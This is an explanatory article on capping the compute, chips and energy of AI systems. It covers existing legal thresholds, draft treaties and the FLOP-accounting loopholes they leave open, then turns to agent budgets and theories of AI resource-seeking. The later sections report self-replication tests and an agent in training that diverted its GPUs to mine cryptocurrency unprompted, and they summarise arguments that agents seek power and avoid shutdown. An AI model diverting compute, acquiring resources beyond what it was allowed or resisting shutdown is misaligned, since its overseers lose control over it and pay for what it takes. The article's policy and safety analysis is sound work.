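# Caps on the Compute and Energy of AI Systems

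## What a cap on AI resources limits, and why

A cap on AI resources is a binding upper limit on the computation, chips, electricity or other physical resources that an AI system, its developer or a country may use. Some proponents want to limit what AI systems can do, or to deny a system the means to do large-scale harm. Others are mainly worried about how much electricity data centres use. The proposals differ in what they count and where they apply, and several have never become law. Governments already write amounts of computation into AI legislation, but the best-known statutes, in the European Union, California and New York, impose duties on developers of large models without forbidding any amount of computation.

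### Totals, speeds and electricity

In AI, "compute" means calculating capacity, which is measured in two ways. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The total calculation a job requires is measured in FLOP, while a machine's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these steps it performs each second. A slow machine can do as much calculation as a fast one if it runs for longer, so limiting speed is different from limiting the total. Electricity use also has a rate, called power and measured in watts, and a total, called energy and measured in watt-hours.

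Chips differ in speed, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, and a chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

Developers use compute for training and inference. Training builds or changes a model by using large amounts of data to adjust its internal numbers, called weights. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but answers go out to millions of people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites two estimates of inference's share that predate ChatGPT. Google estimated that inference took 60% of its machine-learning energy from 2019 to 2021, and a figure from Amazon's cloud business put inference at 90% of workload.

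The same authors describe an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s. At 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip unit, the cluster draws about 25.5 megawatts before cooling and networking. Its rated speed is 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in American law, would occupy the whole cluster for 58 days and use about 35 gigawatt-hours. Real training runs operate below the rated speed. At half speed, the run would take 116 days and, if the power draw stayed the same, use twice the energy.

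### Four places to put the limit

A ceiling on one training run limits the total FLOP that run can use, and some proposed treaties take this form. Under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, the owner of the Amazon-sized cluster could finish a permitted run in about six days and start another the next day. The ceiling does not limit the number of runs, the number of chips or any inference. The counting rule also matters, because a developer who could count each round of further training as a new run could exceed the ceiling in steps.

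A cap can instead apply to one running system. It may limit the system's speed in FLOP/s, or it may set an agent budget, which limits what an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking its own actions) may spend, use or obtain during a task. Unless the rule also covers copies, the operator can run a thousand of them. Copies can add capability as well as scale. Sastry and colleagues note that many copies of a language model working in parallel, with a selection among their answers, can perform better than one.

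An allotment limits the amount or share of compute a company or country can use, but leaves theholder to decide what to use it for. A holder allotted 20,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP by running them at full speed for a year. It could put all of that into one training run, divide it into 63 runs of 10^25 FLOP, or serve customers and train nothing.

The last place to apply a cap is a building's electricity supply. A limit in megawatts restricts how fast the building's computers can calculate at any moment, and a yearly limit in megawatt-hours restricts how much they can calculate in a year. Both limits apply to all computing in the building, including non-AI work such as weather forecasting. Neither fixes the amount of compute. If the owner replaced the H100s with chips that did twice as much work per watt, the same 25.5 megawatts would support the equivalent of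 40,000 H100s.

"Cap" in the general sense covers any binding limit, however it is enforced. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of the work by Sastry and colleagues, uses "compute caps" more narrowly to mean built-in limits on how many other chips each AI chip can connect with, which are one way to enforce a limit on large training runs.

### The reasons for a limit

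The case for capping training compute starts from its link with capability. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Developers paid for this growth because more compute kept producing better models. Researchers describe this pattern with "scaling laws", in which a language model's error in predicting the next word falls roughly as a power of compute, C^(−a), where a is a small positive constant, for a given design and training method. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the error by about the same proportion. If this holds, a cap on C limits how far the error can fall.

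But prediction error is only loosely related to the dangers that concern regulators. Skill at a particular task can jump suddenly as a model grows, though some researchers attribute part of the suddenness to all-or-nothing scoring. Specialised models can be dangerous even with little compute, and better training methods change the relation between compute and error. Sastry and colleagues therefore call training compute "only a high-level proxy" for capability. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, similarly describes training compute as a useful proxy and points to its link with benchmark scores. Training compute is good enough to identify the few general-purpose models at the frontier, and developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. However, it is a poor guide to which of two similar-sized models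 is more dangerous.

A second argument for a cap is that it limits the harm a system can do once it exists, because running more copies for longer takes more chips and electricity. This argument is most persuasive to people who expect AI agents to acquire resources as a step towards almost any goal. But some harms require few resources. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a frontier model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, and note that a pathogen design from a single use of a model could spread widely. A resource limit is therefore better suited to harms that grow with the number of copies, such as a large automated hacking campaign, than to harms that follow from one answer.

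Energy limits also have an environmental rationale, separate from both arguments. They aim to reduce the burden of generating electricity, so a kilowatt-hour used for harmless translation counts as much as one used to train a frontier model. This aim can conflict with restraining capability. A more efficient chip lets an operator do the same work with less energy, but it also lets an operator under a fixed energy limit train a larger model. Someone who wants to restrain capability would regard the larger model as a failure of the limit, while an environmental regulator might be satisfied. Energy use can still serve as evidence of compute. Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the European Commission use a model's estimated training energy, along with cost and time, to indicate how much computation went into it.

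### Why regulators look at chips

Building an AI model takes compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. In February 2024, Sastry and eighteen co-authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and elsewhere made what is still the best-known case for regulating compute in particular. Their case rests on four properties of the hardware.

Large clusters are detectable because they fill buildings the size of several football fields, need heavy cooling and draw dozens of megawatts. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. But an owner could hide chips underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite image of a data centre does not show whether the machines inside are training a model.

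Chips are also excludable, since whoever holds one can refuse to let others use it, and two customers cannot occupy the same chip at once. By contrast, anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Hardware is quantifiable too, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory, while there is no comparable unit for a research team's talent.

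The remaining property is the small number of suppliers. According to Sastry and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. A government that wants to know where chips go can therefore start with a few firms. These shares describe the early 2020s, and Sastry and colleagues warned that they could change.

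The paper argues against waiting to regulate harmful uses, as governments do with most products, because copies of a finished model are too easy to hide. A thief can run stolen weights on modest hardware in another country, out of reach of the law that bound the developer. Building the model, however, takes a large, visible installation. This supports monitoring development but does not by itself justify a cap. The paper does not claim otherwise. It prescribes no policy and advises regulators to leave small-scale computing alone, and its authors disagreed about which mechanisms would be desirable.

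### Thresholds in existing law

Legislators have so far mostly adopted trigger thresholds, levels above which a developer takes on duties such as testing or reporting but which it may still exceed. An early American example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, required companies to report to the government any training runs above 10^26 operations and any computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

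The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which places it in the class of models with systemic risk. This is the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which incorporates amendments up to 27 July 2026. The preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data towards the total, as well as the main training run. A provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The *EU AI Act* then requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A provider that meets these requirements may still train a model with 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP.

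California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets a higher threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The developer of such a model must publish a transparency report at release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

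New York's RAISE Act copies that definition almost word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the normal reporting period to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Section 1428 in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. These requirements are the same however far above 10^26 the developer goes, so the clause does not cap compute.

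An earlier version of the New York law barred large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Amendments in March 2026 removed the ban, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Even that ban depended on a model's risk and set no maximum for compute.

The same number would have different effects as a trigger and as a cap. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in its data to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. If 10^26 FLOP is a trigger, each of these models means more paperwork for its developer and more for the regulator to review. If it were a cap, xAI could not lawfully have trained Grok-3 at that size, and later models would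 also have had to stay below the limit.

A trigger aimed at frontier models has to rise as ordinary models grow. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains the 10^25 figure as a way to capture the most advanced models, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the state's definitions. A cap meant to hold capability down would instead have to stay where it is, or fall as training methods improve.

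## Ceilings on training runs and running speed

These ceilings exist only as proposals, most of them draft treaties. One of the plainest is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) by Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture. It would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and have governments regulate those above 10^21 FLOP. The ban covers developing, possessing and using such systems, and applies to armies as well as companies. Miotti's *Taking control* (2025), a later edition of a policy paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, keeps the 10^24 limit but lets one international laboratory exceed it.

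Anthony Aguirre would limit running speed as well as training. His *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023) left the two limits unspecified, as N and M, and gave 10^25 FLOP and 10^16 FLOP/s as illustrations. *Keep the Future Human*, his 2025 essay for the Future of Life Institute, proposes specific ceilings in the chapter *How to not build AGI*. They are 10^27 FLOP for the computation behind any AI output and 10^20 FLOP/s for the rate at which a system runs.

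The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, which is further training that turns a raw model into a usable product or improves it at particular tasks.

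*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a plan by Bilge that would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP and would ban models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanisms for a global pause. It cites 10^25 FLOP as an example from regulatory proposals of a threshold that triggers closer scrutiny, but does not propose it as the level for its own ban.

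| Proposal | Ban | Duties short of a ban | Running speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, draft treaty | AI systems above 10^24 FLOP | Regulation from 10^21 FLOP | None |
| Aguirre, 2023 | Left open; 10^25 FLOP as an illustration | Registration from a hundredth of the ban | Left open; 10^16 FLOP/s as an illustration |
| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | More than 10^27 FLOP behind any output | Reporting from 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
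| Bilge, in *International Agreements on AI Safety* | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Joint laboratory only, from 10^23 FLOP | None given |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No level of their own | 10^25 FLOP, cited as an example | 10^20 FLOP/s for a whole cluster, cited as an example |
| Scher and colleagues | Training runs above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP | None, but more than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities |

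### Why the numbers differ by a factor of a thousand

A cluster of 20,000 H100s running at 40% of its rated speed would take about a day and a half to perform 10^24 FLOP and four years to perform 10^27.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. Scaling laws do not settle this, because they predict a model's error, which someone still has to connect to real abilities, and because they assume that training methods and data stay the same, while both are improving fast. A developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and MIRI thinks that may be too late. It compares the situation to driving in fog toward a cliff an unknown distance ahead, and says the driver should brake.

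So MIRI put its ceiling below the current frontier. It does not think that today's frontier models are dangerous in the relevant sense, but it thinks they may be close. AI companies have begun to say they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help novices with biological and chemical weapons, and AI already seems to be speeding up work inside the companies. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that MIRI describes as near the frontier, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so both are over the ceiling. A training run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars.

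The low figure also allows for delay. MIRI expects one to two years to pass before an agreement takes effect, and it cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. On that estimate, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the start of the agreement would match the capability of a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP using methods available at the time of writing, which is roughly the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B.

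MIRI considers such a low ceiling tolerable because it would not apply to existing models. People could go on using any model that predates the agreement, including those far above 10^24 FLOP, and could post-train it within the 10^23 limit, but they would not get larger successors to today's chatbots. The draft also leaves room to exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

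Miotti also sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, but his treaty bans possessing or using models above it, including those that already exist. GPT-4, which Aguirre puts at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would become illegal to run. The reasons in Miotti's policy paper are that 10^24 is "around the size of ChatGPT", that GPT-4 already scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam, and that some experts expected human-level AI within a few years. He also cites a 1998 forecast by Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. These are reasons to think that AI of that size is near human ability on certain tests, but they are weak evidence that it could cause a catastrophe. Developers have since released models about a hundred times larger without the disaster he feared. That record weakens MIRI's case less, because MIRI treats 10^24 as a safety margin and never claimed that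 danger begins there.

The cap in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* has a much narrower purpose, which is to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He chose 10^27 FLOP because no system at the time had been trained with that much compute, so no developer would have had to withdraw anything. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that combines high capability, generality and autonomy, he relies mostly on liability law. Developers of such systems would be liable for any harm regardless of fault, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could avoid these rules by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable, or by using no more than a tenth of each cap, which is 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for running the system.

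The two camps' limits differ by a factor of a thousand, but their views are closer than that suggests. Aguirre calls a compute limit a blunt tool that is unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless it is quite low. Scher and colleagues choose such a limit, and add a ban on certain research, because they want to stop development before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research and don't trust liability or licensing to achieve that. The camps mainly disagree about whether governments can safely manage AGI once it exists. Anyone who thinks governments can do so has little reason to accept a limit a thousand times lower, while 10^27 will seem far too high to those who think they can't.

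Aguirre's proposals show how hard it is to place a ceiling just above the frontier. In 2023 he wrote that 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4, might mark the boundary between human-competitive and superhuman ability. Two years later he proposed a limit a hundred times higher. He allows that a larger or smaller number may prove justified as people learn how capability grows with compute. But if each version of a proposal sets the ceiling above the largest model so far, the ceiling will keep rising until someone adopts it.

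MIRI acknowledges that a high ceiling has a practical advantage, because a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. It decided to give this advantage little weight.

Training runs below MIRI's lower limit of 10^22 FLOP need no permission. MIRI set the limit there so that hobbyists and ordinary computer users would not cross it by accident. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, monitors would probably work from a list of approved methods and flag any algorithm developed after the agreement began. MIRI calls the arrangement a gamble that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods available before the agreement, or with 10^22 FLOP and methods developed in secret afterwards. A government worried mainly about unemployment might want even lower limits, because it would object to any new model that improved on the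 existing ones.

All these authors expect the numbers to change. Miotti proposes a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review them, and the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* would give an international agency the power to lower the limit as algorithms improve or raise it if developers can guarantee safety.

### What counts towards the total

A ceiling in FLOP depends on which FLOP are counted, and MIRI admits that the accounting still has ambiguities. Aguirre favours the widest possible count. In 2023 he already included the computation used to prepare data and to build any neural network that serves as an ingredient of another, and he referred readers to a proposal by Dalrymple for the details. The *Appendixes* define the "compute causal graph" of an AI output as the set of all computations that could have changed that output if their results had been different, including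 doubtful cases. The count extends back through every earlier model that contributed and stops only where a human has significantly changed the input.

The choice of rule can decide whether a model is legal. Suppose a developer trains one model, the teacher, with 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The teacher then generates 10^12 tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic data, which is text for training another model. Generating a token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each of the model's active parameters, the weights it uses for that token. If the teacher has 10^11 active parameters, each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP and the whole text takes 2 × 10^23. The developer then uses 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train a second model, the student, on the text.

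If only the last run counts, the student's total is 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the preamble to the EU's AI Act, generating synthetic data also counts, which raises the total to 5 × 10^23. Aguirre's rule adds the teacher's training, for a total of 1.3 × 10^24, so the student would be illegal under a ceiling of 10^24. His rule treats distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, in the same way, so all the compute used to train the larger model counts toward the small model's total.

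Fine-tuning raises the question of whether the compute used to train the original model counts toward a cap. Someone who downloads DeepSeek-R1 and spends 10^22 FLOP adapting it has, on Aguirre's count, a model of 4.01 × 10^24 FLOP, far below his ceiling of 10^27. Under a ceiling of 10^24, the same count would prohibit any adaptation of existing large models. MIRI's separate post-training limit avoids this by counting only the new compute. It has to add successive rounds together, because otherwise a developer could apply 9 × 10^22 FLOP twenty times.

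Any treaty that leaves today's frontier models in use must also specify whether new models may be trained on their outputs. If only the compute for the new training run counts toward a 10^24 FLOP cap, a developer can stay under the cap while using the outputs of a model that took a hundred times as much compute to train. If the older model's training compute also counts, the new model is over the cap before its own training begins.

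The widest count includes the computation behind AI-written web pages, which a developer who gathers training data from the web will now collect along with other text. Under the conservative reading, one unedited page from GPT-4 adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP to the total. The definition describes a set of computations, so a hundred such pages add that amount only once. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP leaves room for it, but a ceiling of 10^24 would put almost any model that learned from recent web text over the limit. A low ceiling therefore needs a narrower rule, or a workable test of when a person has edited a text enough that the computation behind it no longer counts.

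The *Appendixes* does not count models that a developer trains and then discards by human judgement. A company could make a hundred attempts at 9 × 10^26 FLOP each, have an employee choose the best, and report 9 × 10^26. If a program made the same choice, the total would be 9 × 10^28, because the results of the losing attempts would have affected the outcome. The exemption is understandable, since developers often abandon experiments and an honest one should not be penalized for failures. But it gives companies a reason to have a person approve what a program has already picked. Companies would probably prefer a narrower count in any case. Aguirre notes that the guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, count less compute than he would and are less precise.

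A cap on operations must also define what counts as one operation. Computers can store numbers in 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and chips work faster with shorter numbers. Aguirre warns that a chip's speed can vary by a factor of ten or more with the precision of the arithmetic and the design of the computer. In 2023 he standardised on 16-bit operations and called for conversion factors. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and gives no conversion. Developers now do most training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so under Miotti's definition a company could argue that its run contained hardly any FLOP. Even Aguirre's own figures probably mix precisions. He equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, and the tenfold difference probably comes from crediting the B200 with lower-precision arithmetic.

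Al Ramiah and colleagues considered other quantities, including memory operations and the speed of the links between chips, which help to show what a cluster can do. They judged these too complex and variable to serve as the main limit. They also pointed out that a limit on each chip or device does not limit a training run, because a developer can split the run into pieces that each stay below the limit. The metering system therefore has to keep a running total of the work across chips.

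### Sixteen chips

Scher and colleagues support their training ceiling with a hardware limit that would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000.

The number is based on how long a small cluster would take to break the ceiling. At 40% of their rated speed, sixteen H100s perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Dividing 10^24 by that speed gives about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or 5 years. MIRI gives 730 days. Lower number precision would explain the difference. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. When they estimate costs, Scher and colleagues assume that it runs at half its 8-bit speed, and at that speed sixteen H100s would need about two years.

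Sixteen chips is still a strict limit. It amounts to two servers, which a university department or start-up might buy without being able to build a superintelligence. Sastry and colleagues advised regulators to leave such small-scale computing alone. The rule would also cover clusters that do no AI work, because it is based on the number of chips, not their use.

MIRI accepts that setting the training threshold too low would forgo a huge amount of value, but it considers setting it too high the worse mistake because that would be very dangerous. It leaves the figures open to negotiation. Owners of more than sixteen chips could still use them in a monitored facility, so the hardware rule is less severe than it first looks. MIRI also has good reason to keep the chip limit low, because relaxing it enough to satisfy most small users would make the training ceiling largely ineffective. If the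 limit were 160 chips, an unmonitored owner could reach 10^24 FLOP in six months at 40% utilisation. With 1,600 chips, it would take 18 days.

The more serious objection is that a limit of sixteen chips may be too high. A cluster of that size needs 5 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only six months to reach the post-training limit of 10^23 and 18 days to reach 10^22, where monitoring is supposed to begin. Anyone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could pass both lower thresholds unobserved. The hardware rule therefore supports the outright ban fairly well but does little for the lower limits. MIRI concedes that clusters of this size probably cannot be reliably monitored, and says only this about the outright ban: a two-year run would be unprecedentedly long and might be detected.

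Owners could also combine their clusters. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from Google DeepMind in which large-scale training worked with about a hundredth of the communication capacity previously needed between machines. If a hundred owners with sixteen chips each could train a model together over ordinary networks without losing speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days.

### Speed ceilings and the meaning of "one system"

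A limit on training does not slow a finished model, so Aguirre adds a second ceiling, on running speed, of 10^20 FLOP/s. This corresponds to 100,000 H100s at full speed. A model with 10^11 active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token, so the ceiling permits 5 × 10^8 tokens a second, or 5 million streams of text at 100 tokens a second each. Aguirre estimates that about 7 tokens a second keeps up with human thought, so each stream would run at about fourteen times the human pace.

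The definition of a system determines whether 5 million streams is the most an operator may run or only the most that one system may run. If each conversation counts as a system, each uses 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, one five-millionth of what the law allows, and the operator can run as many as it has chips for. The ceiling would then affect only an enormous cluster devoted to a single line of work.

If a system is instead defined as everything a company runs from the same model, the ceiling limits how many customers the company can serve. A popular chatbot could reach it even if its users were only asking for recipes, so hitting the limit would have little to do with danger. The company could then get around the limit by training a slightly different version for each continent and calling them separate systems.

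The *Appendixes* come closer to a workable answer. They define a system's rate as the computation that goes into its next output divided by the time since its last one, and they use the same causal test as for training to decide which computation counts. The computation of a thousand agents that read one another's messages is therefore added together, while two strangers' conversations with a chatbot count separately because neither affects the other. This suits a speed ceiling, since a large group of cooperating copies is what most worries people about fast AI.

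But the same pages also give a shortcut, which is to use the speed of the whole cluster as a good approximation for a model running at a steady rate. This works if the cluster is working on one task, but if it is serving 5 million unrelated users, the approximation is 5 million times too high for each conversation. An inspector can check the shortcut by counting chips. Applying the proper definition requires access to the operator's software and traffic to see which agents communicate with each other. A treaty would have to specify which method to use.

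Even under the causal definition, 10^20 FLOP/s is a loose limit. Ten thousand cooperating copies of the model in the example would use 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, one five-hundredth of the limit. Reaching even the reporting level of 10^18 FLOP/s would take 50,000 copies.

Aguirre's earlier illustration of a 10^16 FLOP/s ceiling had the more demanding aim of keeping the most powerful and general systems at a speed people could follow, because humans cannot stay meaningfully involved in a system that works dramatically faster than they do. He estimated that an AI needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to process text at human speed, partly from leaked information that GPT-4 used 560 trillion FLOP per token. That figure looks about a thousand times too high, since at two operations per parameter it implies 280 trillion active parameters. A figure of 560 billion FLOP is more plausible. The error matters because a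 model with 10^11 active parameters could produce 50,000 tokens a second under a ceiling of 10^16 FLOP/s, enough for 500 streams that each run much faster than a person thinks.

Aguirre's 2023 essay also suggests a better tool for that aim, a compulsory minimum interval between successive computations in any system whose earlier computation exceeds some threshold. An interval of a tenth of a second between tokens, for instance, would limit each stream to ten tokens a second on any hardware. The rule would not limit how many copies run, so a government worried about both speed and the number of copies would also need a ceiling in FLOP/s.

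Aguirre's two ceilings also interact, because *Keep the Future Human* applies the 10^27 FLOP cap to all the computation behind an output, including computation done while the system runs. An AI agent whose every step depends on the steps before it would reach the cap in 116 days at the maximum speed of 10^20 FLOP/s, or in 58 days if training had already used half of the allowance. After that, it could not lawfully produce more output unless a person had intervened enough to break the causal chain. MIRI and Miotti set no comparable limit on how long a permitted model may run.

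## Limits on what an AI agent may use and acquire

The treaty ceilings count only computation, but an AI agent can also spend money, rent chips, open accounts and order goods. An agent budget would cover all of these. Operators already have an everyday reason to set one, since they may not learn what an agent has spent until the bill arrives. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) recounts a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification, unnoticed, for eleven days, which cost their owners $47,000. At that average rate of about $180 an hour, a $500 limit would have stopped them within three hours.

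The safety case for agent budgets depends on the more contested claim that a capable agent will tend to gather resources whatever its goal is.

### Why an agent might gather resources

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) listed acquiring resources among several "drives" that he expected advanced AI systems to have. A system built to prove theorems and one built to sell shoes would both do better with more computers and more money, so each has a reason to obtain them. Omohundro concluded that even a system with a harmless goal could do harm unless its designers took care. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into what is now called instrumental convergence, the thesis that many of the same means serve very different goals. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes the resources in physical terms, as time, space, matter and free energy that a system could turn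 into extra hardware, backups and protection.

Giving an AI a modest goal may not solve the problem. Bostrom's example is an AI that has to make exactly a million paperclips. When it finishes, it cannot be certain that it counted correctly. Suppose it puts the chance of a miscount at 1 in 10,000, and a better camera would reduce that to 1 in a million. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the camera adds 0.000099 to the expected score. Since the goal gives no weight to anything else, that gain is enough to justify buying the camera, and then a second camera and a guard for the warehouse.

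*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alexander Turner and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the argument. It models an agent as moving between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and examines which actions would be best under many different reward functions. It defines the "power" of a state as how well an agent acting optimally can do from there, averaged over those reward functions.

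Suppose an agent can go either to a dead end or to a junction that leads to any of three final states. The dead end is also a final state. Each of the four final states has a random reward between 0 and 1, and only the final state matters. The dead end has a power of 1/2, and the junction has a power of 3/4, which is the expected value of the best of three rewards. The best of the four final states is beyond the junction three times out of four, so going to the junction is optimal for three-quarters of the reward functions.

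The theorem generalises this example. If the options that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another, then under most ways of assigning rewards to states, the action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal. Safety researchers care about this because being switched off, like the dead end, leaves an agent with fewer options.

The result is about options, so money and chips matter only as far as they give an agent more options. The action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal, because gaining power may be a detour. In a counterexample in the paper's appendix, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is more likely to be optimal.

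Applying the theorem to trained models requires further assumptions. The theorem describes agents that act perfectly, though Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends it to agents that fall slightly short. In the junction example, an agent that always gets within 0.1 of the best available reward would still average at least 0.65 from the junction and at most 0.5 from the dead end. But a trained model may have a collection of habits that happened to score well in training, without maximising any reward function, even roughly. Developers also select models that finish tasks and follow instructions, rather than drawing goals at random. This selection could make resource-gathering much rarer than a count over all possible goals suggests, or more common if it helped the model score well in training.

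In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes the argument even for ideally rational agents. He supposes that an agent's desires are random and works out which choices rationality would then favour. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires, but no better than even odds that the agent will choose to acquire resources. One reply is that resources matter for what they make possible later, and his models include no actions of that kind. His finding also supports Bostrom's paperclip example, which requires only a bias against leaving things to chance, because the agent in it buys cameras only to remove doubt.

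### What trained models have done

These arguments cannot establish how often trained models will gather resources, but tests provide some evidence about whether they can. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives results from RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one test, the model must buy compute from a cloud provider. On 11 of the tests, the success rate rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining compute and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto the compute and keep their access to it.

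The institute used simplified versions of the real tasks. It cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself or would try to unprompted. The early stages still matter most for an agent budget, because a limit on compute and money would take effect there.

An AI agent in a Chinese training project used some of the graphics chips supplied for training to mine cryptocurrency, although no prompt had mentioned mining and the tasks did not require it. *Let It Flow* (2025), by the joint team that built the open-source agent, called ROME, describes how the team found out. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, and the team suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. When the alerts recurred, the team compared their timing with the training logs and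 found that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

The team describes behaviour like this as an instrumental side effect of reinforcement learning. This goes beyond the evidence, because nothing in the team's account links the mining to a goal the money would have served. The account also relies on the team's own logs and gives no figure for the chip time lost or the number of episodes. It still shows that an agent in training can divert compute without being told to. A limit on acquiring new chips would not have prevented this, since the team had supplied the chips. A limit on chip-hours would have restricted the amount of mining, and a rule about permitted uses would have covered it directly.

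### Limits inside and outside the goal

One way to restrain the paperclip agent is to make its goal penalize spending on resources. Suppose every dollar it spends subtracts a millionth from its score. The first camera, which adds 0.000099, is then worth buying only if it costs less than $99. Removing the remaining 1-in-a-million doubt is worth at most a dollar, so the agent soon stops.

The price restrains only what it covers. If the goal counts dollars and ignores free services, the agent has a reason to use as many free services as it can find. More fundamentally, developers cannot program a goal directly into a language model. They can train or prompt the model to economise, and then observe whether it does. Ye and Tan cite work on TALE, a method that gives a model a token budget for its reasoning. TALE reduced token use by 68% and lowered accuracy by less than 5%, but models often exceeded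 tight budgets. Such an instruction therefore reduces spending on average but does not enforce a cap.

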